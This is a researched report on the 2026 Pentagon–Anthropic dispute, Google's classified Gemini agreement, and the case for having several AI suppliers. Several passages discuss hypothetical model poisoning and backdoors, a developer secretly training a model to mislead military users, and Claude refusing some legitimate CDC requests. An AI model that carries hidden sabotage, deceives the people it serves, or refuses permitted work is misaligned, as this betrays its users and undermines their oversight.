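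Michael wrote the formal justification, a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He argued that Anthropic had become riskier in stages: it insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for a role in approving operations, became "increasingly hostile" in the press, and questioned the use of its technology in an operation. He also warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change how it behaves during a war. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes passages from the memorandum, none of which concerns having too few suppliers.

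The legal definition offers an innocent explanation for that omission. Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Depending on one company is not sabotage or subversion, so citing it would have done little to support the legal finding. The two posts are better evidence of motive, because Trump and Hegseth could give any reason they liked there.

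On the morning of 4 March, a day after the date on the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." He was still willing to work with Anthropic if they could agree on terms. The court noted that this was hard to reconcile with his description of the company as an unacceptable threat, though it is more consistent with his stated wish to have all four suppliers.

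### Michael's argument for several suppliers

Before the order, officials speaking anonymously cited their dependence on Claude as a reason to be careful about removing it. Michael appears to have been the first official to argue on the record that the Pentagon needed more than one supplier. He did so after the order, in the *All-In* interview published on 6 March.

There, Michael described the "whoa moment" after the Maduro raid. He feared that Anthropic might cut off access, or that a rogue developer at the company might "poison the model" so that it misled its users. So he called Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and told him, "I need multiple solutions," in case the talks with Anthropic failed. Michael said Altman agreed to help but also urged him not to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk.

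OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, hours after the order. Michael had evidently begun looking for another supplier before the break, though he explained why only afterwards. That early search is better evidence that he was worried about dependence than anything he said in March, when he also had an unpopular decision to defend.

It also fits the rest of what he told *All-In*. He wanted every company's model on the same terms because, he said, "I need redundancy", and he wanted to see whether the models became more alike. If they did, he might eventually need only two suppliers instead of four.

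The risk to the Pentagon depends partly on what Anthropic could do to a model after delivering it. Michael said the company controlled Claude inside Amazon's government cloud and could change it. But Anthropic gave the court evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it hands over a fixed model and cannot access, alter or shut it down afterwards. The Pentagon and the cloud providers test each new version before anyone uses it in operations.

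On that evidence, Michael's fear of a sudden shutdown was exaggerated. A second supplier would still have been useful, because Anthropic could decline to provide newer models, and even a model that never changes can refuse a request or make a mistake at a bad moment. These problems can arise without a hostile company, so the case for a second supplier is stronger than the case for calling Anthropic a saboteur.

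Michael made the argument more general at the McAleese defense conference on 17 March. "Without getting into the specifics about Anthropic", he said, the problem was that the Pentagon had "one primary provider", which "doesn't work for the Department of War" or for any complex organization, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO ‘pretty confident’ about life after Anthropic*. He wanted "ideally all options", which he might narrow down later.

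This argument no longer depended on Anthropic's conduct and would apply equally to a supplier that accepted every Pentagon demand. It is close to what Stanley told CNBC six weeks later. But in a court declaration dated the same day as his conference remarks, Michael defended the designation by citing Anthropic's conduct, including the reported question to Palantir and a leaked memo in which Amodei had attacked the Pentagon. The government needed evidence against Anthropic specifically in court, while at the conference Michael could present the change as ordinary good management.

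Stanley was already working on the same plan. He told Bloomberg that the Pentagon was "actively pursuing multiple LLMs" (large language models) (*Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, Bloomberg Government, 17 March 2026).

### How hard Claude would be to replace

At McAleese, Michael said he was "pretty confident" the Pentagon could replace Claude within six months. He said it had deployed OpenAI's model in the previous few weeks and that Gemini would be next. He acknowledged that Claude was particularly good at coding, but said people were using the different models in very similar ways, "so the disruption is, we think, minimal."

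Stanley was more cautious. He told Bloomberg that it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products that US forces were using in operations against Iran.

Two days later, Reuters reported in Air Force Times (2026) that Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors who worked with Claude considered it better than the alternatives, and that some were in no hurry to give it up. One contractor said that career IT staff hated the decision because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". The contractor also complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

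They had practical objections too:

- Joe Saunders, chief executive of the government contractor RunSafe Security, said that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.
- Palantir had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build many of the prompts and workflows in its Maven Smart System. It would have to rebuild parts of the software as well as install another model, according to a person familiar with the matter.
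- An official said that staff were now doing some of Claude's work by hand, with tools such as Microsoft Excel. This included searching large datasets.
- Developers who had built AI agents to sift through data expected to lose them.

Most of these people spoke anonymously, and those who had built their work around Claude had a reason to want to keep it. Saunders knew the process from helping the military adopt AI chatbots, but he was estimating how long certification could take. Michael had helped bring about the change, so he had an interest in making it sound easy. The users' account of the practical work is more convincing because it is specific and agrees with what Scientific American reported about removing Claude one integration at a time.

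Michael may also have been right about the models themselves, since another model might summarize an intelligence report about as well as Claude does, even if installing it takes months. He had conceded on *All-In* that he still had to untangle Anthropic from the Pentagon's systems.

If the Pentagon could switch models with the minimal disruption he promised, its dependence on Anthropic was less alarming than he had said two weeks earlier. He could answer that an orderly change over six months is very different from losing the only model during an operation. That distinction is fair, but it assumes that six months would be enough time to switch, which turned out to be wrong.

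A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that colleagues were "slow-rolling" the replacement of Claude because they were still using it to build automated workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, expecting the government and Anthropic to settle before the deadline. Contractors were deciding whether to switch quickly to OpenAI, Google or xAI, or to remove Claude in a way that would let them restore it later.

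## Google's agreement to let Gemini be used for classified work, April 2026

When Michael began looking for other suppliers, Google already had a large role at the Pentagon. In March 2026, Gemini was still the only model on GenAI.mil, the unclassified portal. But Google had no agreement for classified work, and some officials doubted the company would stay if it got one.

### From Gemini agents to a classified contract

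In March, Google expanded its unclassified work for the Pentagon. Michael said the company would supply Gemini agents to the Pentagon's three million staff, starting with unclassified networks because most users were there, and "then we'll get to classified and top secret," according to Bloomberg's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026). He also mentioned talks with Google about classified systems.

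Those talks had probably begun weeks earlier. On 26 February, Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, the unit that builds Gemini, wrote to colleagues about press reports that Google was "close" to accepting "all lawful use" terms for classified work. He added that Google had apparently already accepted similar terms for unclassified work. Turner reproduces the message in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), where he also describes his campaign against the deal.

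Google said little in public while Anthropic and OpenAI argued about military terms. In Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic feud could help Google* (2026), Harrison Rolfes of the research firm PitchBook called their feud "a good distraction for another company to come in" and learn from their mistakes.

Google took two more months to sign, perhaps partly because the Pentagon had doubts about the company. The New York Times reported on 18 March, in a passage Turner quotes, that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a military contract in 2018 after staff protests. Google researchers, including its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, had also just signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. A former official told the Times that some in the administration feared Google might "bow out again" even if it agreed to broad use of its AI.

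The Times did not name its sources, and Turner, who recruited Dean and others to sign the brief, has an interest in believing that it mattered. If the Times's report is right, though, some officials had a reason to keep Google from becoming the next sole supplier, whatever terms it accepted.

In mid-April the technology news site The Information reported on the negotiations, citing two people with direct knowledge of them. They said the sides were discussing "all lawful uses" terms and Google had proposed additional language to limit domestic surveillance, according to Reuters' *Google, Pentagon discuss classified AI deal, the Information reports* (2026). The proposed language would also have kept Gemini out of autonomous weapons that had no human in the loop, wrote Host (2026) of ExecutiveGov. Google was therefore asking for limits close to Anthropic's two, though these summaries do not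 show whether its wording would have bound the Pentagon.

Google signed the agreement at 4 p.m. on Monday, 27 April, according to an unnamed person quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The Information reported the deal on Tuesday, the day Stanley spoke to CNBC. A Pentagon official confirmed it to Bloomberg, and a Google spokesperson said the company had amended its existing contract. OpenAI and xAI already had agreements for classified use, so Google became the third company to replace or supplement Anthropic.

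### The terms, compared with OpenAI's and Anthropic's

Google and the Pentagon confirmed the deal but did not release its wording. The Information described the terms, citing one unnamed person, and Reuters repeated them in *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026). OpenAI published extracts from its own contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

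| Subject | Google, as reported | OpenAI, as published | Anthropic's position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permitted uses | "Any lawful government purpose" | "All lawful purposes" | Any use outside its two limits |
| Domestic surveillance | Mass surveillance "should not" happen | No intentional surveillance of Americans, even with purchased data | No mass surveillance of Americans, even with purchased data |
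| Autonomous weapons | "Should not" happen without "appropriate" human oversight | No independent control of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires a human | No fully autonomous weapons with current models |
| Veto over operations | None over lawful decisions | None claimed, but OpenAI can end the contract if the government breaks it | No role beyond its usage policy, on the evidence before the district court |
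| Safety settings | Google must help change them at the government's request | OpenAI keeps "full discretion" | Its two limits concerned uses, not settings |

The agreement's best-established term is the one on permitted uses. A source confirmed to Axios that the agreement allows "all lawful use" (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026). Turner quotes Michael as later saying on the record that Google and seven other companies supported the armed services "for all lawful use cases".

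The other terms come from a single source cited by The Information. Turner criticizes them at length, but he quotes their wording from press reports, so he is not a second source. A Google spokesperson gave some indirect support for the clause on surveillance and weapons, telling Reuters that AI should not be used for either purpose "without appropriate human oversight", nearly the same wording as the reported contract.

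Under that clause, Google's AI "should not be used" for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, including target selection. The clause ends with a condition about "appropriate human oversight and control", but it is unclear whether this applies to surveillance as well as weapons. If it does, the clause would accept mass surveillance that had enough human oversight. Experts consider the clause unenforceable because it puts no obligation on the Pentagon (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*).

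OpenAI's language is firmer but also has gaps. The commitment that its AI "will not" independently direct autonomous weapons applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, and the Pentagon writes that policy. OpenAI says the Pentagon could not loosen the limit by changing the rules, because the contract refers to them as they stood at signing. It also relies on cloud-only access as a technical barrier, arguing that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself.

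On surveillance, OpenAI obtained something close to what Anthropic wanted. On 2 March it announced an added clause that bars deliberate monitoring of Americans, including monitoring that uses "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Amodei had worried about this kind of data, but Michael had found Anthropic's proposed wording too broad. The Pentagon may have found OpenAI's clause easier to accept because the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still allow surveillance that it calls incidental.

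OpenAI added this language after critics attacked the original deal. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* reported that Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, could not point to a clause that prohibited the bulk collection and analysis of data. Nolan reported that Sam Altman later apologized for the deal, calling it "sloppy and opportunistic".

Google also reportedly accepted that it has no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of wanting such a veto, so this term addressed one of his main complaints. The term does not stop Google from declining to renew the contract. OpenAI says it could terminate its own agreement if the government violated the terms. It is unclear whether Google could do the same, and a clause worded only as "should not" would be hard to violate.

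Google may also be unable to see how the military uses Gemini. Its spokesperson described the deal as "API access", meaning the Pentagon's software sends requests to the model through a standard connection. With an ordinary customer, Google could check those requests for misuse. Turner guesses that on classified networks Google instead installs servers with no connection back to the company, which fits the strict separation of classified networks from commercial ones. OpenAI says its own filters and security-cleared staff will let it check whether the Pentagon respects its limits.

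### Who controls what the model refuses

The biggest difference between the two deals concerns the safety settings and filters, which can block a request even when the contract allows it. Google reportedly has to help the government adjust them. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Nolan that Google would have to remove any safeguard that stopped the government from doing something lawful. OpenAI says that it keeps control of its "safety stack", its term for these protections, and will not supply models with their guardrails off.

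Michael's argument for several suppliers reflected his fear, after the Maduro raid, that Claude might refuse a request during an operation. Having a second model helps protect against that, as does the power to have a model's filters changed. The Pentagon apparently got that power from Google but not from OpenAI, so it was willing to use OpenAI even though its model could still refuse lawful requests, a possibility the Pentagon had treated as a danger at Anthropic.

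The Pentagon may have tried to get more from OpenAI. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported on a document in which the military sought a tool with "minimal refusal rates". His news site, The Intercept, obtained the document through a lawsuit. According to a Chinese summary of the story, 凤凰网's *美国防部被曝要求OpenAI提供特别版AI* (2026), the wording appears in an expanded version of OpenAI's 2025 contract, and a separate document shows that the company agreed to that version on 6 February 2026.

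OpenAI denies ever accepting the phrase and says that the document was an early draft. A Justice Department lawyer told The Intercept that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. A Pentagon spokesman said that the phrase was not in any current contract with OpenAI, which leaves open whether an earlier one contained it. Neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon has denied that the Pentagon asked for a model that would rarely refuse.

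Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, judged Google's terms "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence. Bullock agreed that OpenAI seemed to have secured some guarantees that Google lacked, but he warned that unpublished parts of OpenAI's contract might undermine them. The comparison is also uneven because OpenAI chose which passages of its contract to publish, and an unnamed source chose what to reveal about Google's terms.

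The Pentagon got control over Gemini's filters, which it would have had little need for if it had wanted only a backup for Claude. This suggests that it also wanted suppliers with less power to limit its work. But nobody outside the talks knows whether the Pentagon insisted on the term or Google offered it.

### The employees' letter and Google's reply

On the day Google signed, its employees sent a letter urging chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified military work. They wrote that, as people working on AI, they knew that "these systems can centralize power" and make mistakes, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026).

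News reports gave different numbers of signatories:

- On 27 April, The Next Web put the number at more than 580, citing Bloomberg.
- The same day, AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reported more than 600, citing a statement about the letter. More than 20 were directors, senior directors or vice presidents.
- On 28 April, the day of The Information's report, The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* gave a figure of more than 560.
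- By 4 May the total had reached around 1,000, according to one unnamed DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan.

The letter went further than a late-February petition in which about 250 people at DeepMind and Google's research division had asked Dean to stop any military deal that crossed "basic red lines" like Anthropic's. Turner, who organized the petition, also signed the April letter, although he thought a ban on all classified work was the wrong place to draw the line.

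Turner had proposed an alternative in 25 pages of contract language and oversight rules. He asked for human control over each use of force and a ban on using AI to profile people in bulk. He made an exception for systems that shoot down incoming weapons, which would have covered Michael's examples of a drone attack and a hypersonic missile. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, referred him to two senior policy staff, who never gave him an assessment. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms, but argues that Google could then have walked away.

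Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google's parent company, Alphabet, defended the company's position in a memo on 28 April. He wrote that "staying engaged with governments, including on national security," would help democracies benefit from responsible technologies, according to The Verge's *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations* (2026). Google also told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military and planned to continue. The researcher who spoke to Nolan said the memo did not explicitly mention the new agreement and that many colleagues still had not heard of it.

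The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) reported that Google said it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of companies serving national security. A Google spokesperson told Reuters that providing access to commercial models under "industry-standard practices and terms" was a responsible approach. These statements explain why Google wants to work with the military but do not address the researcher's complaint that employees cannot see or verify what the military does with their work.

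### Google's record as a military supplier

The Pentagon officials who doubted Google were thinking of Project Maven. Google had helped the military use AI to analyze drone footage, work that contributed to the selection of targets. In 2018 thousands of employees signed a petition against the project and several resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract, then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. It also dropped its bid for a $10 billion contract that year, according to Turner.

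Google let a contract end. It did not shut off a system during an operation, which Michael later feared Anthropic would do. But the episode showed that a supplier can leave because its employees object, even if its executives want the work.

Google returned to military work in stages. It won a share of the Pentagon's cloud contract in December 2022, and in February 2025 it removed the passage on weapons and surveillance from its principles, citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", as The Next Web recounts. Hassabis, who co-authored the announcement, later insisted that "nothing's changed about our principles". He said their core requirement was that benefits substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Under that test, Google has much more room to accept military contracts than it had under the old list of prohibited uses.

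Employees also have less power than in 2018. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened tech workers and that Google had shut many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Refusing the Pentagon had also become riskier for the company, since Anthropic had just been designated a supply chain risk for doing so. Google signed in April despite a letter from hundreds of staff, which is the best evidence that protest alone would no longer make it withdraw.

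Yet Google had left another military project only weeks before. The Pentagon was offering $100 million in a prize challenge for technology that lets people control swarms of autonomous drones by voice. Google's proposal was among the successful ones, but on 11 February the company told the government it was dropping out. The withdrawal followed an internal ethics review, according to records described in Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest* notes that the company's official reason was a lack of "resourcing". The timing suggests that the review influenced the decision but does not prove it.

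Anthropic had entered the same drone swarm contest during its dispute with Hegseth, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). The Pentagon soon excluded Anthropic as a risk, and one of the companies that replaced it had withdrawn from the drone swarm work.

The drone decision is probably weak evidence of whether Google will keep supplying Gemini. Reviewers can reject a project whose purpose is obvious from the start. Under a contract for "any lawful government purpose", Google does not approve individual uses and may never learn of them, so its reviewers would have much less to object to. The Pentagon has more reason to doubt that Google will build weapons technology than that it will keep supplying a general-purpose model.

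Several employees left over the classified deal. Turner's last day was 9 June, according to Turner's account, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. René Mayrhofer, a director of Android platform security, also resigned, writing that management had "lost its moral compass". He was due to serve his notice from mid-June until August. Dean left in August to found a company with three colleagues, but there is no public evidence that the Pentagon deal was the reason.

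Two more DeepMind employees resigned in October. One was Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist who had called himself "incredibly ashamed" when the deal became public. He told the BBC that Google seemed to have no power to veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI and little knowledge of them, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of the BBC's report. The other, research engineer Sofia Liguori, told Biddle that she objected to Google's work for both the Pentagon and the Israeli military (*Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, 2026). Google told the BBC that it reviewed public-sector contracts through a consistent process and followed its AI principles.

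Google kept the contract despite these resignations. A more immediate problem for the Pentagon was that Google could fall behind its rivals. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that by August, Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late and several top researchers, including a co-lead of Gemini, had left for competing labs. Hegseth wanted the newest models within 30 days of release, but if the department had relied on Google alone, it would have had to wait for Gemini while other companies' models improved.

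## What Stanley told CNBC on 28 April 2026, and what his argument supports

Stanley spoke to CNBC one day after Google's agreement for classified work. CNBC's report, by Seema Mody, combined his remarks with information from an unnamed source, and several outlets that repeated the story attributed both to Stanley. He confirmed less on the record than many headlines suggested, and nothing he confirmed established that anyone had yet used Gemini on a classified network.

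### Who said what

Most of the quotations come from three accounts of the interview: TechRadar's *‘You don’t cook a Thanksgiving turkey in the microwave’*, eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026), and *The Pentagon Is Going Bigger On Google's AI After Cutting Anthropic* (2026) from Briefs, a finance newsletter.

| Statement | Who made it |
| --- | --- |
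| The Pentagon is expanding its use of Gemini | Stanley |
| It is also working with OpenAI and other vendors | Stanley, in paraphrase |
| "Overreliance on one vendor is never a good thing" | Stanley |
| AI is saving "thousands of man hours" every week | Stanley |
| Each use needs "the right technology" | Stanley |
| Anthropic's Mythos model was a wake-up call | Stanley, in paraphrase |
| Google's latest model is in use on classified work | A person familiar with the deal, whom CNBC did not name |
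| Google supports both classified and unclassified government projects | A Google spokesperson |
| The Pentagon is not currently working with Anthropic | A Pentagon spokesperson |

Briefs attributes the claim that Gemini is now running on classified projects first to the Pentagon's AI chief, speaking to CNBC, and later to the person familiar with the deal. TechRadar's headline says the Pentagon confirmed the classified use, but its text attributes this to CNBC's source. CDO Magazine's *Google Signs Classified AI Deal with Pentagon* (2026) says Stanley confirmed the deal itself. Tom's Hardware reported that Stanley, speaking about the deal, called it a priority to avoid depending on a single vendor. However, none of the published quotations from Stanley mentions the agreement or classified networks, and his phrase "never a good thing" is weaker than Tom's Hardware's "a priority".

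A Pentagon official confirmed the agreement to Bloomberg the same day, but it is less clear whether anyone was using Gemini for classified work by then. Google had signed only the day before, and getting a model approved and working on a secret network usually takes months. Engineers may have started early, since Michael had said in March that Gemini would be next. But the unnamed person may have been describing what the contract allowed rather than actual use. TechRadar wrote that Gemini "will be used" for classified projects, while Briefs wrote that Google "is using" its latest model on them.

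Stanley may simply have been confirming an expansion of Gemini that involved only unclassified work. *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says* (Salcedo, 2026) reports that on 27 April the Pentagon announced it was adding two newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, to its AI portal.

The Pentagon spokesperson's statement about Anthropic may have meant that the two sides were doing no new business. It cannot have meant that the military had stopped using Claude, because Vincent reported that the Pentagon was still moving classified work off Anthropic's models in September. The halt in new business was not necessarily permanent, since Trump had told CNBC a week before the statement that a deal to bring Anthropic back was "possible".

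### The hours saved

eWeek quotes Stanley's full sentence, which begins "There's a lot of different things that are saving thousands of man hours". Briefs and Android Authority's *Google is back in the defense business* (2026) credit the savings to Gemini. He may have meant Gemini, but "a lot of different things" could also include other AI tools.

He did not explain how anyone had measured the savings. A good estimate would require data on how long each task took before and how much time staff now spend checking the model's answers. It would also have to leave out work that nobody would have bothered to do by hand.

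Taken literally, "thousands" of hours a week is a small saving for the Pentagon. Stanley told Congress in May that GenAI.mil, the unclassified portal, had more than 1.2 million users. If he meant 10,000 hours, each user would save an average of 30 seconds a week. The Pentagon's three million people work about 120 million hours a week, at 40 hours each, so the saving would be less than 0.01 percent of their time. Stanley may have been thinking of a few specific tools, or speaking loosely.

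His written testimony included no figure for hours saved. In June, Michael also promoted the benefits of AI, citing a large rise in its use. But fewer than half of Pentagon staff were using it, and it was still unclear whether the work they produced was any good, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*.

The time savings do not strengthen the case for having several suppliers. Gemini was the only model on GenAI.mil until 31 August, so any hours the portal saved before then were saved using a single vendor. Stanley's warning applied to that portal as well, and adding two more Gemini models did not reduce its reliance on Google.

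### The right tool and the spare tool

After warning about overreliance, Stanley added, "We're seeing that, especially in software." He probably meant Claude, though he did not name Anthropic in the quoted remark and might have meant business software in general. Michael had made much the same argument in March.

Stanley also argued that different jobs need different tools. "You don't cook a Thanksgiving turkey in the microwave," he told CNBC, because you need "the right technology for the right use case to achieve the right outcome." This is a reason to buy several models even if every supplier is perfectly reliable, since one model might be better at writing code and another at translating intercepted messages.

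But the two arguments can conflict. If the Pentagon gives each job to the model that does it best, each job depends on one supplier again. If that supplier's model becomes unavailable, the models chosen for other jobs may be poor substitutes.

To have a real backup, the Pentagon needs two models that can do the same job on the same network, and staff who have practiced with both. That means paying for a second integration that may be slightly worse and is rarely used. Stanley's remarks do not show whether he wanted this or only a wider choice. His answer to Congress in May was also about choice.

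### What can go wrong with a supplier

"Overreliance" covers several different dangers. A second supplier helps with all of them, but only under certain conditions.

| What can go wrong | How a second supplier helps | When it does not help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The supplier leaves, or the government removes it | Work continues on the other model | Nobody has installed and tested that model on the same network |
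| The supplier falls behind technically | Users can move to a better model | The company with the better model is not a supplier |
| The supplier raises its price | The buyer can threaten to leave | Switching would cost more than the price increase |
| The supplier limits what users may do | The other model does the forbidden task | Both suppliers set the same limits |
| A fault affects every user of the model | The other model takes over | Both models depend on the part that failed |

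Google decided in 2018 not to renew its Project Maven contract, which showed that a supplier can leave. In Anthropic's case, the government ordered the supplier's removal. A buyer has more control when it removes a supplier than when a supplier leaves, because it can get the replacement working first.

A customer can also protect itself against a supplier's sudden departure by holding its own copy of the model. Fortune (2026) describes how the AI company Cohere gives customers a model to run in their own data centers, including on systems with no internet connection. Cohere has no remote access to those systems and cannot revoke the service. Cohere competes with the larger AI companies and has an interest in promoting this arrangement, but a customer that already holds a working copy does keep it when the supplier leaves. The customer loses access to newer versions, so a backup supplier becomes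 more important over time.

Stanley gave CNBC a good example of the danger of falling behind. On 7 April, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model with advanced cybersecurity abilities, and limited access to it because of the risks. According to the newsletter Briefs, Stanley called the release a wake-up call and said the Pentagon was "taking this very seriously" to prepare for "a whole raft of AI-enabled capabilities." Briefs does not put "wake-up call" in quotation marks, so the phrase may be the newsletter's own.

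These remarks fit badly with the exclusion of Anthropic. The Pentagon had called Anthropic a security risk, but the company had just released Mythos, the model that most worried the Pentagon's AI chief. Three other suppliers could not give him that model, although the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had reportedly begun using it anyway. Nobody can reliably predict which company will have the best model next year, so a buyer worried about falling behind has a reason to keep access to every leading company.

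A company whose model is hard to replace can charge more when its contract comes up for renewal, although the dispute with Anthropic was not about money. A rival helps the Pentagon bargain only if the Pentagon could realistically switch. If removing the old model takes more than six months, the supplier knows that the threat to leave is not fully credible.

In February, Pentagon leaders talked most about the danger that a supplier would limit how they could use its model. Fortune (2026) reported in May that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted terms similar to Google's, and that only Anthropic had refused. Adding any of the AI developers among the five that accepted would give the Pentagon a model it could use for tasks Anthropic prohibits, unless the model itself refused them. But if every supplier adopted Anthropic's two limits, having more suppliers would not help.

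The more the Pentagon's suppliers have in common, the less extra suppliers protect it against software faults. Models can share weaknesses even when rival companies build them.

### An illustration with four suppliers

Suppose that each of four suppliers has a 10 percent chance of becoming unusable in a given year, and that one supplier's failure doesn't change the chance of another's. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The chance that all four fail in the same year is 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.0001, or 0.01 percent.

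A shared cause, such as the failure of a cloud service on which all four models run, would make them all fail together. If it has a 5 percent chance of happening in any year, the total chance of a complete failure is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0001, or about 5.01 percent. The second term covers the years without the shared failure, when the suppliers can still all fail separately. The shared cause makes a complete failure about 500 times as likely.

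| Number of suppliers | All fail, no shared cause | All fail, with a 5% shared cause | At least one fails, no shared cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.95% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.10% | 27.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.01% | 34.4% |

If a shared cause can disable every supplier at once, adding a second supplier cuts the chance of complete failure from 14.5 percent to about 6 percent, and adding a third and fourth cuts it by less than one more percentage point in total. After that, the Pentagon would gain much more by putting its models on separate clouds than by signing a fifth company.

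The last column of the table shows a drawback of having more suppliers. With four, the chance that at least one becomes unusable during the year is about one in three. This hardly matters if another model can take over its work. But if each model has its own specialty, as Stanley's turkey remark suggests, there will be more occasions when some users lose their tool than with a single supplier, although each will affect fewer people.

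The models on the Pentagon's classified networks probably depend on some of the same systems. Only a few clouds have approval for secret data, and Palantir's Maven Smart System can run several companies' models, so a fault in Maven could cut users off from all of them. A speaker on a podcast from Brookings, a think tank, described the same problem in cybersecurity. Companies that seem separate often use the same software and cloud providers, so an attack on one vendor can expose them all. Another guest, Rhea Siers, warned that reducing one party's risk "usually relocates it rather than removes it."

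In his previous job, at Amazon Web Services, Stanley helped US intelligence agencies move to the company's cloud and adopt AI, according to the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group that tracks officials' ties to industry. His published remarks to CNBC do not mention shared clouds.

### Adding Google and removing Anthropic

Stanley's argument is a good reason to let Google work on classified networks. Claude had been the only frontier model there until that winter, and OpenAI's models had arrived only weeks before he spoke. Adding Gemini would make the Pentagon less vulnerable to most of the dangers above, even if it were somewhat worse than Claude.

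The same argument counts against removing Anthropic. The CDAO had signed four frontier companies in July 2025, and the February order reduced them to three. Google was already one of the four, so its April agreement allowed an existing supplier to do classified work but did not add a new one. If Anthropic had stayed, the Pentagon would have had four companies with classified agreements.

In the illustration, going from four suppliers to three raises the chance of complete failure only from 5.01 to 5.10 percent when there is a shared cause of failure. If three other models had been running on the classified networks in February, the Pentagon could have dropped Claude without losing much redundancy. But no other frontier model was publicly known to be there, and a supplier that had only signed a contract could not take over Claude's work. Most of the harm from removing Claude therefore came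 during the transition, while it was being phased out and its replacements were not fully in place.

Michael did not need to expel Anthropic to recruit another company, because he had asked OpenAI for help before the talks with Anthropic collapsed. His defenders could still argue that the break forced a slow department to act, and that it ended up with more classified suppliers than before. The order may well have sped things up.

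Federal judge Rita Lin treated these as separate decisions in March, when she temporarily blocked the ban. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) neither required the Pentagon to use Anthropic's products nor stopped it from lawfully moving to other AI providers. The Pentagon could add Google, or stop buying Claude, without showing that Anthropic was dangerous.

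Officials could justify expelling Anthropic as a danger only by also assuming that a supplier able to limit how the military uses its model is a threat in itself, even when other suppliers are available.

### The Pentagon's case for that premise

A backup helps only if users notice that something is wrong. When a model refuses a request, the user can see the refusal and try another model. But if a company secretly trained its model to give slightly worse advice about weapons, the model would appear to work, and users would have no reason to switch. Extra suppliers don't solve this, and each one is another company that the Pentagon has to trust.

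Michael made a version of this argument in his memorandum of 2 March, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes. He warned that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors. Government lawyers later focused on their fear that Anthropic could secretly train a model to follow the company's own moral and political views before delivering it. On this view, Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms was evidence that the company held strong opinions about military work and would act on them.

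Even an obvious refusal can be dangerous if there is no time to react. In Michael's example of a hypersonic missile, troops have 90 seconds, so a second model would be useful only if it were already running alongside the first and ready to take over automatically.

In 2025, a commercial version of Claude rejected some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, an incident the government cited repeatedly in court. An agency that studies diseases has legitimate reasons to ask questions that would look alarming from an ordinary customer, and a military planner has even more.

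The Pentagon also argued that declining to buy from Anthropic would not be enough. Claude had reached classified networks inside Palantir's software, and other contractors could build it into their products too. The Pentagon's lawyers claimed that ordinary purchasing rules would not give enough protection against a subcontractor.

### The reply

The argument about secret changes is serious, but it applies to every AI company. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Google, OpenAI or xAI could also train a model to mislead the military. If that possibility were enough to exclude a supplier, the Pentagon could not use any of them.

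The government therefore needed a reason to suspect Anthropic in particular. Its remaining reason was distrust, based on the company's public criticism, its insistence on limits and a reported question about one operation. None of this is good evidence of planned sabotage. Anthropic had told the Pentagon what it would not allow and had offered to help it stop using the company's models. Someone planning to corrupt a model in secret would have had a better chance by signing the contract without objecting.

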